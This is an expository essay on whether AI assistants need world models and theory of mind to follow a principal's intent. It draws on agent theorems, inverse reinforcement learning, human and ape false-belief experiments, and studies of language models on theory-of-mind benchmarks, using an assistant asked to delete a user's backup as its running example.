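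By giving such an agent different goals and watching what it does, an observer can estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The method resembles a series of bets. Suppose an agent can start a backup, and an observer wants to know how often backups finish. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. One is to press a blue button and then have at most *k* of the next 100 backups finish, and the other is to press a red button and then have more than *k* finish. A good agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If it switches from red to blue as *k* rises past about 80, then about 80 percent of backups finish.

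The guaranteed accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on depth. For a true probability of 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 6 percentage points at depth 101 but 30 points at depth 5. Raising the failure rate to 0.5 at depth 101 increases the bound to only 8 points. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have learned its environment in detail, while one that is good at five-step tasks may have learned little about it.

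Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

At depth 1 the bound gives no information about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues explain this with a second theorem about *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy may put no limits on the probabilities. To achieve something in a single step, an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, whether that action works 90 percent or 10 percent of the time.

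Many requests to an assistant are like this. If the woman asks for one deletion and the assistant either deletes or warns, the results about long goals don't imply that it has a model of anything. The argument for a model then has to rely on how the assistant copes with changed conditions, as in the 2024 theorems, which cover single decisions. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed conditions also takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows which events usually follow which, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

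The 2025 theorem has a more serious limitation for intent following, because it assumes the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and nobody can see a principal's beliefs. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to master every goal of a given depth. If it sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random, goals that offer a choice between just two sequences are enough.

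But Cifuentes's goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. He notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the agent has nothing to learn.

For an assistant, the choice of goal therefore matters. If its developer counts a request as a success when the woman clicks "thanks", the assistant can observe whether it met the goal, and these theorems give no reason to think it must have learned what she wants. If success means that her actual wishes were met, the goal refers to a hidden state, and Cifuentes's result is at least relevant. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, because the optimal policies in his proof wander at random until they succeed.

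### What counts as a model here

The theorems may seem to contradict Riemer and colleagues' point that methods with and without an explicit model can express the same policies. Richens and colleagues even title one of their conclusions "No model-free path to general agents".

Both claims can be true because "model" means something different in each. For Riemer and colleagues, a model is a component that the system builds and consults when it chooses an action. In the theorems, an agent has a model if someone who knows its goals could calculate the model from its policy. Two systems with the same policy therefore have the same model in this sense, whatever happens inside them. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

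This sense is weak enough to include some systems very unlike minds. A huge table that listed a good decision for every combination of conditions and observations would contain the same information, much as Block's machine contains its programmers' idea of a sensible conversation. The theorems don't show that a robust assistant represents its principal's beliefs, her desires and the facts separately. Inferring that structure from recoverable information requires a further argument, perhaps one based on the size of the table or on how training works.

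The new theorems improve on Conant and Ashby's more famous good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. A controller that did the same thing in every state would have a deterministic policy, but nobody could work out from it how the environment behaves.

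Another problem is that the theorems apply only to agents that can handle a very wide range of changes. Even if each of the six variables in the office had only two values, someone could leave each one alone, fix it at either value or swap the two. That makes 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, combinations, and the agent must handle every mixture of them. Some are strange, such as an office where everyone believes the opposite of what the notices say. No developer tests an assistant on anything like this range, so good test results don't establish that the theorems apply to that assistant. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, though it would be less complete.

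The theorems are more useful in contrapositive form. If an observer can't recover some fairly strong causal link from an assistant's policy, the assistant must do badly under some change in conditions, as the disk and notice rules do. Defenders of the behavioral view can accept this and reply that nobody will use the assistant in an office where everyone believes the opposite of the notices. How much of the model an assistant needs then depends on which changes its principal will meet, and we can't determine that from the theorems.

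### When the agent has to work out its situation

In both of Richens's papers, the agent knows which conditions or goal it faces. A real assistant is rarely told conditions such as "she heard about it by phone". *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but has to work out from experience which of several sets of conditions it is in.

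They prove that if two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that point. Suppose good agents always reach it, a wrong choice there lowers the reward by at least 1, later rewards are not discounted, and the agent's regret is at most 0.1 in each environment. The probability distributions of its memories in the two environments must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

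To test this, Yamin and colleagues built a small maze with a corridor leading to a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are secretly swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19 percent of episodes, worse than the 50 percent it would have achieved by committing to either branch, because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 percent, and a memoryless agent that knew whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time.

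The researchers then tried to read from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the researchers' accuracy was no better than chance, since nothing had happened yet to reveal the swap. After agents with memory had tried one branch and come back, accuracy rose to 97 to 100 percent. For the memoryless agent, it stayed at chance.

The two versions of the backup case, with the failure notice read or unread, have the form that Yamin and colleagues analyze, although they don't discuss any case like it. An assistant that does well in both versions must remember something that differs between them. That could be a representation of her belief or a note that she opened a file. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in memories doesn't imply that anyone could recover from them how the environment works. Their proof that this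 can be done covers only an agent whose memory is also enough to predict how well each action would do on a range of extra test goals.

They also report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended Richens and Everitt's result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment. This extension would help apply the result to conversations, where each of the assistant's replies may change what the woman believes.

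### Inferring what a person wants

All these theorems assume the goal is known. An assistant that follows intent aims to give the principal what she wants, and someone has to find out what that is. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer a person's goals from her actions. They write her goals as a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer that knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything a person would do in any situation. The observer then tries to explain her behavior as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all her biases, lapses and false beliefs.

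Any reward function is compatible with a person's observed behavior, because some planner would turn it into exactly that behavior. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to delete her only complete backup. She may want to keep a copy and be mistaken about the disk, or she may know the state of the disk and want no backup. Looking horrified afterward would not settle which is true, because horror is also behavior, and some planner would produce it in a woman who got what she wanted. The evidence does not exclude that explanation, and we dismiss it only because of what we assume about people.

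Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits a speaker's behavior doesn't help identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. In one, she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, everything she does is what she wants at that moment, so she never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants the opposite and always chooses what she likes least. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length, with the desires reversed and a planner that reverses them back.

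Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanations people would accept are much longer than the absurd ones. They reason that a sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how large the effect was, which people it applied to, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

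People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, and call these *normative assumptions*. A developer could build in such an assumption, for example that someone horrified by a result probably didn't want it.

This is a problem for both views of intent. An assistant with perfect literal theory of mind could predict the woman's every word, but its predictions wouldn't determine what she wants. An assistant that represented her beliefs and desires separately would have the same problem unless its design or training favored the right way of explaining her behavior in terms of the two. Applying Richens and Everitt's theorem to a principal's mind doesn't solve this, because it takes as given what would count as serving her.

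Developers therefore have to assume something about how people's desires lead to their actions, and the assumption may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine three standard assumptions. The simplest is that people act optimally. The second, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to e<sup>*βQ*</sup>, where *Q* is the reward the action leads to if the person acts optimally afterward, and a larger *β* means fewer mistakes. The third, *maximal causal entropy*, is that people seek reward while keeping their choices as random as they can. Skalse and Abate note that real human behavior differs detectably from all three.

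How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate point out that if a developer only wants a machine to copy an expert, the inferred reward function doesn't have to match the expert's real aims, as long as the copying works. It does have to match if the developer wants to know what someone is trying to achieve. This is close to the difference between the behavioral view of intent following and the view that it requires a model of the speaker's mind, though a principal who is mistaken doesn't want her mistake copied.

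*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, studies how far inferred rewards can be from the true ones. It counts two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. When people are Boltzmann-rational, a learner that assumes so infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. But when the assumption is slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be very wrong. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, since the analysis assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly.

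The backup case shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner assumes that the woman is Boltzmann-rational, with *β* = 1, and that she always knows the state of the disk. The second assumption is true 98 percent of the time in the training data. But when the copying has failed without her knowledge, suppose she still asks to delete the old backup nine times out of ten. The learner treats these 9-to-1 odds as evidence of her values and infers that she prefers losing her only good copy to keeping it, by ln 9, or about 2.2 units of reward. An assistant that acted on this model of her mind would delete her files without warning, while an assistant with no model of her, only a rule never to delete the last complete backup, would save them.

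## Evidence from human conversation and animal research

People often follow each other's intent from requests as incomplete as the woman's, and they mostly get it right. If they do this largely by habit, a system could be about as reliable as a helpful colleague without constantly modeling the person it serves. Even if people depend on working out what the speaker believes, a machine might not have to, but their mistakes and successes could show where habits stop working.

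### The director experiment

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, tested whether adults use what they know about a speaker's mind when they interpret her words. A "director" told each participant which objects to move around a grid. The participant had hidden an object in a bag, so he knew what it was and knew that the director didn't. Occasionally the director's words fit the hidden object better than the one she meant. For example, she might say "move the tape" when a roll of tape was in the bag and a cassette was in plain view. She could only mean the cassette, because she didn't know the bag held a roll of tape.

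Participants tried to move the hidden object in 30 percent of these cases, according to figures in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016). In four chances, 71 percent of participants did so at least once, and 46 percent at least twice. Nobody did when the hidden object didn't fit the director's words. If everyone erred at random in 30 percent of cases, about 76 percent would err at least once in four tries, so the 71 percent need not mean a general breakdown.

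The mistakes continued in a second experiment, where participants believed the director was wrong about what was in the bag. Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults can tell their own beliefs from other people's when they stop to reflect, but don't reliably use this ability to understand what others say. This gap between having the ability and using it resembles the one between literal and functional theory of mind in language models.

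The director worked for the researchers and read from a script, which Hawkins and Goodman suspected was misleading. When both people know that some objects are hidden from the speaker, a real speaker tends to be more precise, so a listener may reasonably pick whatever best fits the speaker's words. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) tested this online in *The division of labor in communication*, with 116 pairs of people and covered cells in place of the bag. Some directors had to send the original wording, while others wrote their own. Listeners chose the hidden object in 51 percent of the critical cases with the script and 20 percent without it. Independent judges found that the scripted descriptions fit the hidden object at least as well as the intended one. The directors' own descriptions fit the intended object much better than the hidden one, although the directors couldn't see what was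 hidden.

Hawkins and Goodman (2016) argued that the apparent failures of theory of mind were really successes, because listeners were relying on a sophisticated expectation about how speakers behave. This seems too generous, since a listener who fully used what he knew about the director's view would not choose an object she couldn't see, however vague her words were. In the larger study, listeners' errors also correlated strongly (−0.81) with how well the words fit the two objects from the listener's own side of the grid. Real directors seem to have helped mainly by leaving their listeners less to work out.

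The later paper offers a more convincing account, in which taking someone's perspective takes effort and each person makes up for what the other seems not to do. As this account predicts, errors fell from 43 percent on the first critical case to 30 percent on the fourth. But people don't always adapt. Nedergaard and Smith (2024), in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, had pairs guess words from one-word clues. The clue "love" comes to mind easily for "heart", but "cardiovascular" works better. In the first of their three experiments, players didn't seem to get better at taking their partner's perspective, even though they learned after every turn whether the clue had worked.

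Success on the director task is also questionable evidence of theory of mind. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, points out that a participant can perform perfectly by ignoring the covered cells, without ever thinking about the director. She describes an experiment by Santiesteban and colleagues in which people performed much the same when a picture of a camera replaced the director. However, Apperly, Carroll and colleagues (2010), in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, found that adults made more errors when they had to use the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule. If people were only ignoring certain cells in both cases, it is unclear why using the speaker's perspective would be harder.

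### Conversation with little mind-reading

In 2004, the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that conversation works mostly through *alignment*. When one person uses a word or sentence structure, it becomes easier for the other to use it too. They come to use similar expressions and eventually understand the topic in a similar way. Neither has to track what the other believes, because each can rely on their own understanding as long as it matches the other's. When it doesn't, one of them says "what?" or repeats a phrase as a question, and they clear up the misunderstanding. According to Pickering and Garrod, people reason about each other's beliefs in detail only when these simple repairs aren't enough.

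An assistant could do a lot by reusing a speaker's words. If the woman calls last month's copy "the old backup", the assistant can adopt the phrase, and both will mean the same files. But shared words can hide a difference in beliefs. When she mentions "the new backup", she thinks it is complete, while the assistant has access to a log showing that only half of it exists. Nothing in the conversation sounds wrong, so neither has a reason to clarify until the files are gone.

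Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, propose that people have a fast, inflexible system for tracking something like beliefs and a slow, flexible one for reasoning about beliefs themselves. They propose this to explain conflicting evidence. Conversation moves quickly, but experiments suggest that reasoning about beliefs is slow and demanding. Children usually fail standard false-belief tasks until about age four, although infants of 13 to 15 months look longer, as if surprised, when someone acts against their own false belief.

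Apperly and Butterfill draw an analogy with how people handle numbers. Infants and adults can both tell at a glance exactly how many objects there are, up to three or four, but can only estimate larger numbers. Adults can also count, which takes longer but has no such limit. A researcher can therefore tell which system someone is using from their mistakes. They call these characteristic mistakes *signature limits* and look for similar ones in how people track beliefs.

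They suggest that the fast system tracks *registrations*. A person encounters an object when it is within a certain region around her and nothing blocks it from view. She registers it at a place if she encountered it there and hasn't encountered it anywhere else since. Nothing in this definition is psychological, but someone who expects people to act on their registrations will correctly predict that Sally looks in the basket. Registrations only link a person to an object and its properties, so they can't capture how she thinks of the object, or a belief that something is absent. They also don't combine with each other and with desires in the open-ended way that beliefs do.

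The woman mistakenly believes that *every* file has been copied. A registration can't express this belief, so if Apperly and Butterfill are right, a person in the assistant's place would need the slow system to work out why her request is a mistake.

Slow reasoning can also turn into habit. Apperly and Butterfill suggest that a fencer may at first have to work out what an opponent expects, but with practice may come to react directly to the opponent's movements. Modeling the opponent's mind would then have helped create a habit that works without it, but only in situations the fencer has practiced. People can also predict actions from facts instead of beliefs, as in "James ran towards the bus because it was about to depart." This works well as long as James knows about the bus. The rule never to delete the last complete backup also assumes that the person's beliefs match the facts.

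### Cases that turn on the speaker's beliefs

Grice explained meaning through the speaker's intentions. A defender of his view can accept that people understand most requests with little mental effort and still hold that some requests can't be understood that way. Apperly and Butterfill mention a woman who reaches for the salt because she thinks the white grains are sugar and wants to sweeten a pie. Suppose she points at the salt and asks you for "the sugar". You should tell her if she has mistaken the salt for sugar, but pass it if she knows it is salt, wants salt and used the wrong word. Her words, her gesture and the jar are the same in both cases. What she is cooking might help you decide, but only because it is evidence of what she wants and so of which mistake she has made.

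Rubio-Fernández created a case of this kind in the laboratory. She gave 21 pairs of students a simplified director task, in which the follower saw four pictures and understood that the director couldn't see the one on a gray background. In seven later trials, she let the director see that picture too, without telling either student. The director might then ask for "the orange fish" when, as far as the follower knew, she could see only one fish. People often mention colors unnecessarily, so the phrase alone didn't prove that she could see another. But 16 of the 21 followers came to suspect that the director could see the hidden picture. They had used her choice of words to revise their beliefs about what she knew.

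Four followers noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the gray cell. The usual scoring would count them as ideal perspective-takers, but they were the ones who missed what the director knew. The questionnaire asked followers directly whether they had suspected anything, which may have encouraged some to say yes, but all those who did could give examples of the trials that had made them suspicious.

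Speakers also allow for what they don't know about their listeners. In another of their experiments, Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers used about 1.25 more words to describe an object when some cells were covered on their side, even though the objects they could see didn't require the extra detail. The added words would make the listener's job easier whether the speakers were thinking about what the listener could see or only had a habit of being specific when something is covered.

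The woman with the failed backup can't help in this way, because she doesn't know that her belief is false. A speaker who sees a covered cell knows that she is missing something, but the woman has no reason to add "if the new one is complete". People's general success at following requests depends partly on speakers preventing misunderstandings and partly on quick repairs afterward. Neither protects her, because she won't notice the problem and asking what she meant can't undo a deletion. Simple habits may be enough for most requests, but here the assistant has to model her belief or have a rule that happens to cover the case.

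### Reading minds or reading behavior

Animals can't explain their answers, so researchers have to consider carefully what behavior alone can show. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sitting on a stool gave chimpanzees food, with a second bucket of food a few meters away. When the person got up and turned toward that bucket, the chimpanzees rushed there first. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, they stayed where they were for longer. They seemed to interpret the same movement differently because they thought the person had a different goal.

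The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues have argued that results like this can't show that an animal attributes mental states. A chimpanzee can't see a goal, so it would have to infer one from things it can observe, such as the sound and the movement, and then use the goal to predict where the person will go. But it could also go directly from the same observations to the same prediction by using a rule, such as that people who get up after a noise go toward it. The rule and the inference give the same prediction in every test, so the animal's success doesn't show which one it used.

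The same argument applies to false beliefs. Perner and Ruffman, whom Apperly and Butterfill quote, suggested that infants may succeed on false-belief tests by using the rule that "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them".

Like Block's machine, Povinelli's argument shows what is possible, not how likely it is. Someone can always write a rule that fits the result afterward, but the rule explains the behavior only if the animal already had it during the test, through evolution or learning. Researchers can therefore make such an explanation less plausible by testing the animal in a situation for which it is unlikely to have acquired a rule.

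### Testing apes for false beliefs

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed films to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while tracking their eyes. In one film, a man watched someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, "Kong" ran off, in some versions after switching haystacks. The man came back with a stick and walked toward the space between the haystacks. In the other film, Kong hid a stone under one of two boxes and later took it away, and the man then reached for it. The researchers recorded whether each ape looked first at the place where the man would falsely believe Kong or the stone was.

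In the haystack film, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where the man should expect to find Kong. In the box film, 17 of 22 looked first at the expected box. If apes looked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10 percent of the time with the haystacks and about 2 percent of the time with the boxes. When the researchers repeated the haystack film with the same apes, only 19 looked first at the expected haystack, and 12 looked first at the other. The man's movements don't seem to have revealed his choice, because 12 human adults who watched only his approach or his reach couldn't predict it.

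Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) used a task closer to following a request in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*. They found that apes, as a group, helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. But a rule about where people last saw things could explain where apes looked while watching the films, and a similar rule might explain how they helped.

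To get around this problem, the psychologist Celia Heyes had proposed what became known as the *goggles test*. An animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, such as goggles. It then watches another individual use an object that looks the same. If the animal takes into account whether that individual can see, it must be drawing on its own experience, because it has never seen how others behave when using the object.

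In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave 47 apes a version of this test. The researchers showed 23 of them an opaque barrier and the other 24 a barrier that looked identical from a distance but was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man saw Kong hide an object under a box and then went behind the barrier. While he was there, Kong moved the object to another box, then took it out and left with it. The man should still expect the object to be in its original place if the barrier was opaque, but should know that it was gone if he could see through the barrier.

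The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier spent more time looking at the original box while the man reached toward the two boxes. Those that had experienced the see-through barrier showed no preference, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033). However, only 30 apes looked at either box. The groups also didn't differ in which box they looked at first, which was the main measure in the 2016 study. Kano and colleagues argue that looking time gives more consistent results in experiments of this kind, but they also note that attempts to reproduce this design with people have largely failed. The result is interesting, but it would be risky to rely heavily on it alone.

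The experiment makes the original rule much less plausible. All the apes watched the same film, so a rule based only on what happened in it can't explain why their gaze differed. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated rule could explain it. The apes could have learned that only one of the barriers blocks a line of sight, then applied what they already knew about how people behave when nothing blocks their view. They might also have been tracking registrations rather than beliefs. Kano and colleagues suggest testing whether apes can follow false beliefs about what an object *is*, which registrations can't capture.

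An ape that uses the more complicated rule learns something new from its own point of view, applies it to another individual, and predicts that individual's actions in a situation the ape has never encountered. For intent following, this kind of transfer provides much of the practical advantage that defenders of mental-state models claim, whether or not the ape thinks of seeing as something that happens in a mind.

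Another way to test whether people use more than behavior rules is to see whether someone else's view interferes with their own judgments. Apperly and Butterfill describe an experiment in which adults said how many objects they could see in a picture that also contained a human figure. The adults were slower when the figure could see fewer objects than they could, even when they never had to consider its view. If they were only using a rule to predict behavior, they would have no count from the figure's position to confuse with their own. But Rubio-Fernández reports Heyes's argument that experiments like this need a comparison with lifeless objects, in case people are responding to something simpler than a point of view.

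### One variable or many rules

Some researchers, notably the psychologist Andrew Whiten, have suggested that an animal reads minds in a useful sense when it links many observations to many responses through a single *intervening variable*. Suppose five cues can reveal whether a rival knows about some food, and the rival's knowledge affects four of the animal's decisions. Separate rules linking each cue to each decision would require 20 connections. A variable that stands for "he knows about the food" requires only nine, one from each cue and one to each decision. The difference grows with the number of cues and decisions.

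Simplicity doesn't settle the matter, though. Apperly and Butterfill note that both sides in the dispute about infants claim to have the simpler account. The two sides may be counting different things, since a single variable needs fewer connections, while a list of rules needs no concept of a mental state. With only two cues and two decisions, however, either arrangement needs four connections. Evolution or training may also leave a system with a clumsy collection of rules, even where a single variable would be simpler. And even a system that has such a variable may use it to represent a line of sight rather than what anyone knows.

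The argument is more useful as a prediction about learning. If several decisions depend on a shared variable, a new cue should change all of them, whereas separate rules would change one at a time. Kano and colleagues gave their apes a new cue but measured only where the apes looked, so they tested only one decision.

A developer could test the assistant in several situations. Suppose it learns that failure notices in this office now go to a colleague and that the woman no longer sees them. If it tracks what she knows, it should warn her before it deletes the old backup, before it overwrites it, and before it sends her manager a report in which she says all the backups are complete. If it becomes more careful only about deletions, it has probably learned a rule about deletions.

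## Question-and-answer tests and what happens when they are altered

Testing language models on stories about beliefs raises the same problem as testing apes, because a rule about behavior can give the same answers as reasoning about minds. But language models are much easier to experiment on. Researchers can change one word in a story and ask the question again, look for rules that would pass a whole test, or train a model on one test and try it on another.

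### The dispute over GPT-4

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that some of OpenAI's language models could pass false-belief tasks. He used two kinds of story. In one, as in the Sally-Anne task, someone moves an object while another person is away. In the other, a container is mislabeled. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate.

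Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that, for the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of them, which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to the performance of six-year-old children. Kosinski argued that researchers must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests.

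Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied to the first version of Kosinski's paper, in which GPT-3.5 had done best. In the original story, GPT-3.5 put the probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate at 99 percent. The probability was still 95 percent when Ullman made the bag transparent, 98 percent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 put the probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket at 99 percent, although Mark had moved it.

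Some answers depended on details unrelated to beliefs. Ullman added to the story that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag, then asked GPT-3.5 what she loved eating. It correctly favored popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the text made it favor chocolate.

Ullman argued that a revealing failure should count for more than many successes. A machine that gets 100 easy multiplication problems right but can't do 213 × 261 has probably just memorized the answers. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested changes like Ullman's more systematically. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that with transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 percent of the time. Kosinski had found that GPT-4 was right 90 percent of the time on the unaltered stories.

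Ullman assumed that people would find his changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models both did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones the researchers wrote. GPT-4 also scored higher than people at recognizing irony and understanding hints. The GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's. The 757 people who tried the altered stories also failed half of the variants, although Hu and colleagues note that people did better than the models.

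### Why a model might fail an altered story

To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a reader has to realize that Sam can see through the plastic, that she looks at the bag when she reads its label, that she recognizes the popcorn, and that she therefore doesn't trust the label. Pi and colleagues tried to find out which step GPT-4 was missing by spelling out one step at a time. They used 14 stories and asked GPT-4 about each version 20 times. GPT-4 had two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time.

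| What the story says about the container | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| It is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that GPT-4 lacked knowledge of the world, not the ability to represent beliefs. They argue that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it has trouble inferring that someone can see what is inside. A lack of everyday knowledge does seem to explain part of the failure. GPT-4's accuracy doubled when the story included the detail that the woman looked at the container, which people would assume if she had read its label.

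But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference. The largest improvement came from telling it that she recognized the contents, which is very close to telling it what she knew. GPT-4 could apparently use what she knew when the story supplied it, but often failed to infer it from what was in front of her. Making that inference is a central part of theory of mind, and an assistant has to infer what someone knows from signs such as an unopened notice.

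The wording of a story can also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a writer to mention only what matters. In their hypothetical example, the transparent-bag story also says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. In real life this would be too obvious to notice, but stating it in the story may suggest that Sam has to rely on the label.

A model may also have the right answer and not commit to it. In one of Strachan and colleagues' stories, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear. In 349 responses to questions of this kind, the GPT models said only twice that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right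 every time. It had scored well below people on the original question because it was too cautious, which a developer could not have learned from the score alone.

The open model LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the same test and made mistakes in only one run. However, the correct answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge was always "no". Strachan and colleagues' follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B simply tended to say that people don't know things.

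### Rules that pass the tests

Kosinski had included control stories to rule out some simple explanations of the models' success. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argued that researchers should go further and build their case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as they do when studying animals. For example, researchers should test whether a model has only learned to associate some features of a story with an answer.

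One response was to write harder tests. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate stories meant to make models fail, and called the resulting benchmark ExploreToM. But a test that is hard for today's models may still contain patterns a model could learn to exploit.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched eight popular benchmarks for such patterns. They showed a language model a small sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest rules that might produce those answers. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule counted as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 percentage points higher than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also measured how well superficial features, such as an answer's length, predicted whether it was correct.

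Four of the eight benchmarks (ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM) had serious shortcuts. On these, the rules scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o, a strong general model OpenAI released in 2024.

The most striking shortcut is in Hi-ToM, a benchmark whose questions can involve several minds at once, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The answer is usually where the beans were when Nathan left the room, so Emma and Jack can be ignored. This rule answers 95 percent of the benchmark's questions correctly, and 99 percent of those with three or four levels of belief. It would be close to the correct method for a question about Nathan alone, because people generally expect things to be where they last saw them, but for the longer questions it leaves out most of what the benchmark was supposed to test.

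In ExploreToM, one rule answers questions about rooms by naming the only room in the story, or the one the story emphasizes most. A second answers questions about containers by naming the last one mentioned. Together they get 87 percent right. A third rule, for questions about where something was at the beginning, raises this to 91 percent.

At least one shortcut on Zhong and colleagues' list is also the correct way to answer the question. In ToMi, when a question asks where an apple "really" is, the answer is always the last container it was put in. Because such questions aren't about anyone's belief, counting them toward a model's theory-of-mind score is a problem.

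As with the chimpanzees, the fact that a rule could explain success doesn't show that the model used it. If GPT-4o had relied on the rules consistently, it would presumably have scored about as well as they did, but it did much worse. Zhong and colleagues accept that the flagged benchmarks may be fine for evaluation. They are mainly concerned about training, which gives a model thousands of chances to learn a rule and reinforces the rule when it works.

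### What models learn from flawed tests

Zhong and colleagues trained two small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on ExploreToM. The versions have 3 billion and 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the researchers gave a model questions with the correct answers and adjusted it to produce those answers. In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model produced its own answers and got a reward when they were right. They did this with and without having the model write out its reasoning first. They then tested the models on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM, which the models had not trained on.

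| Percent correct | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement without reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

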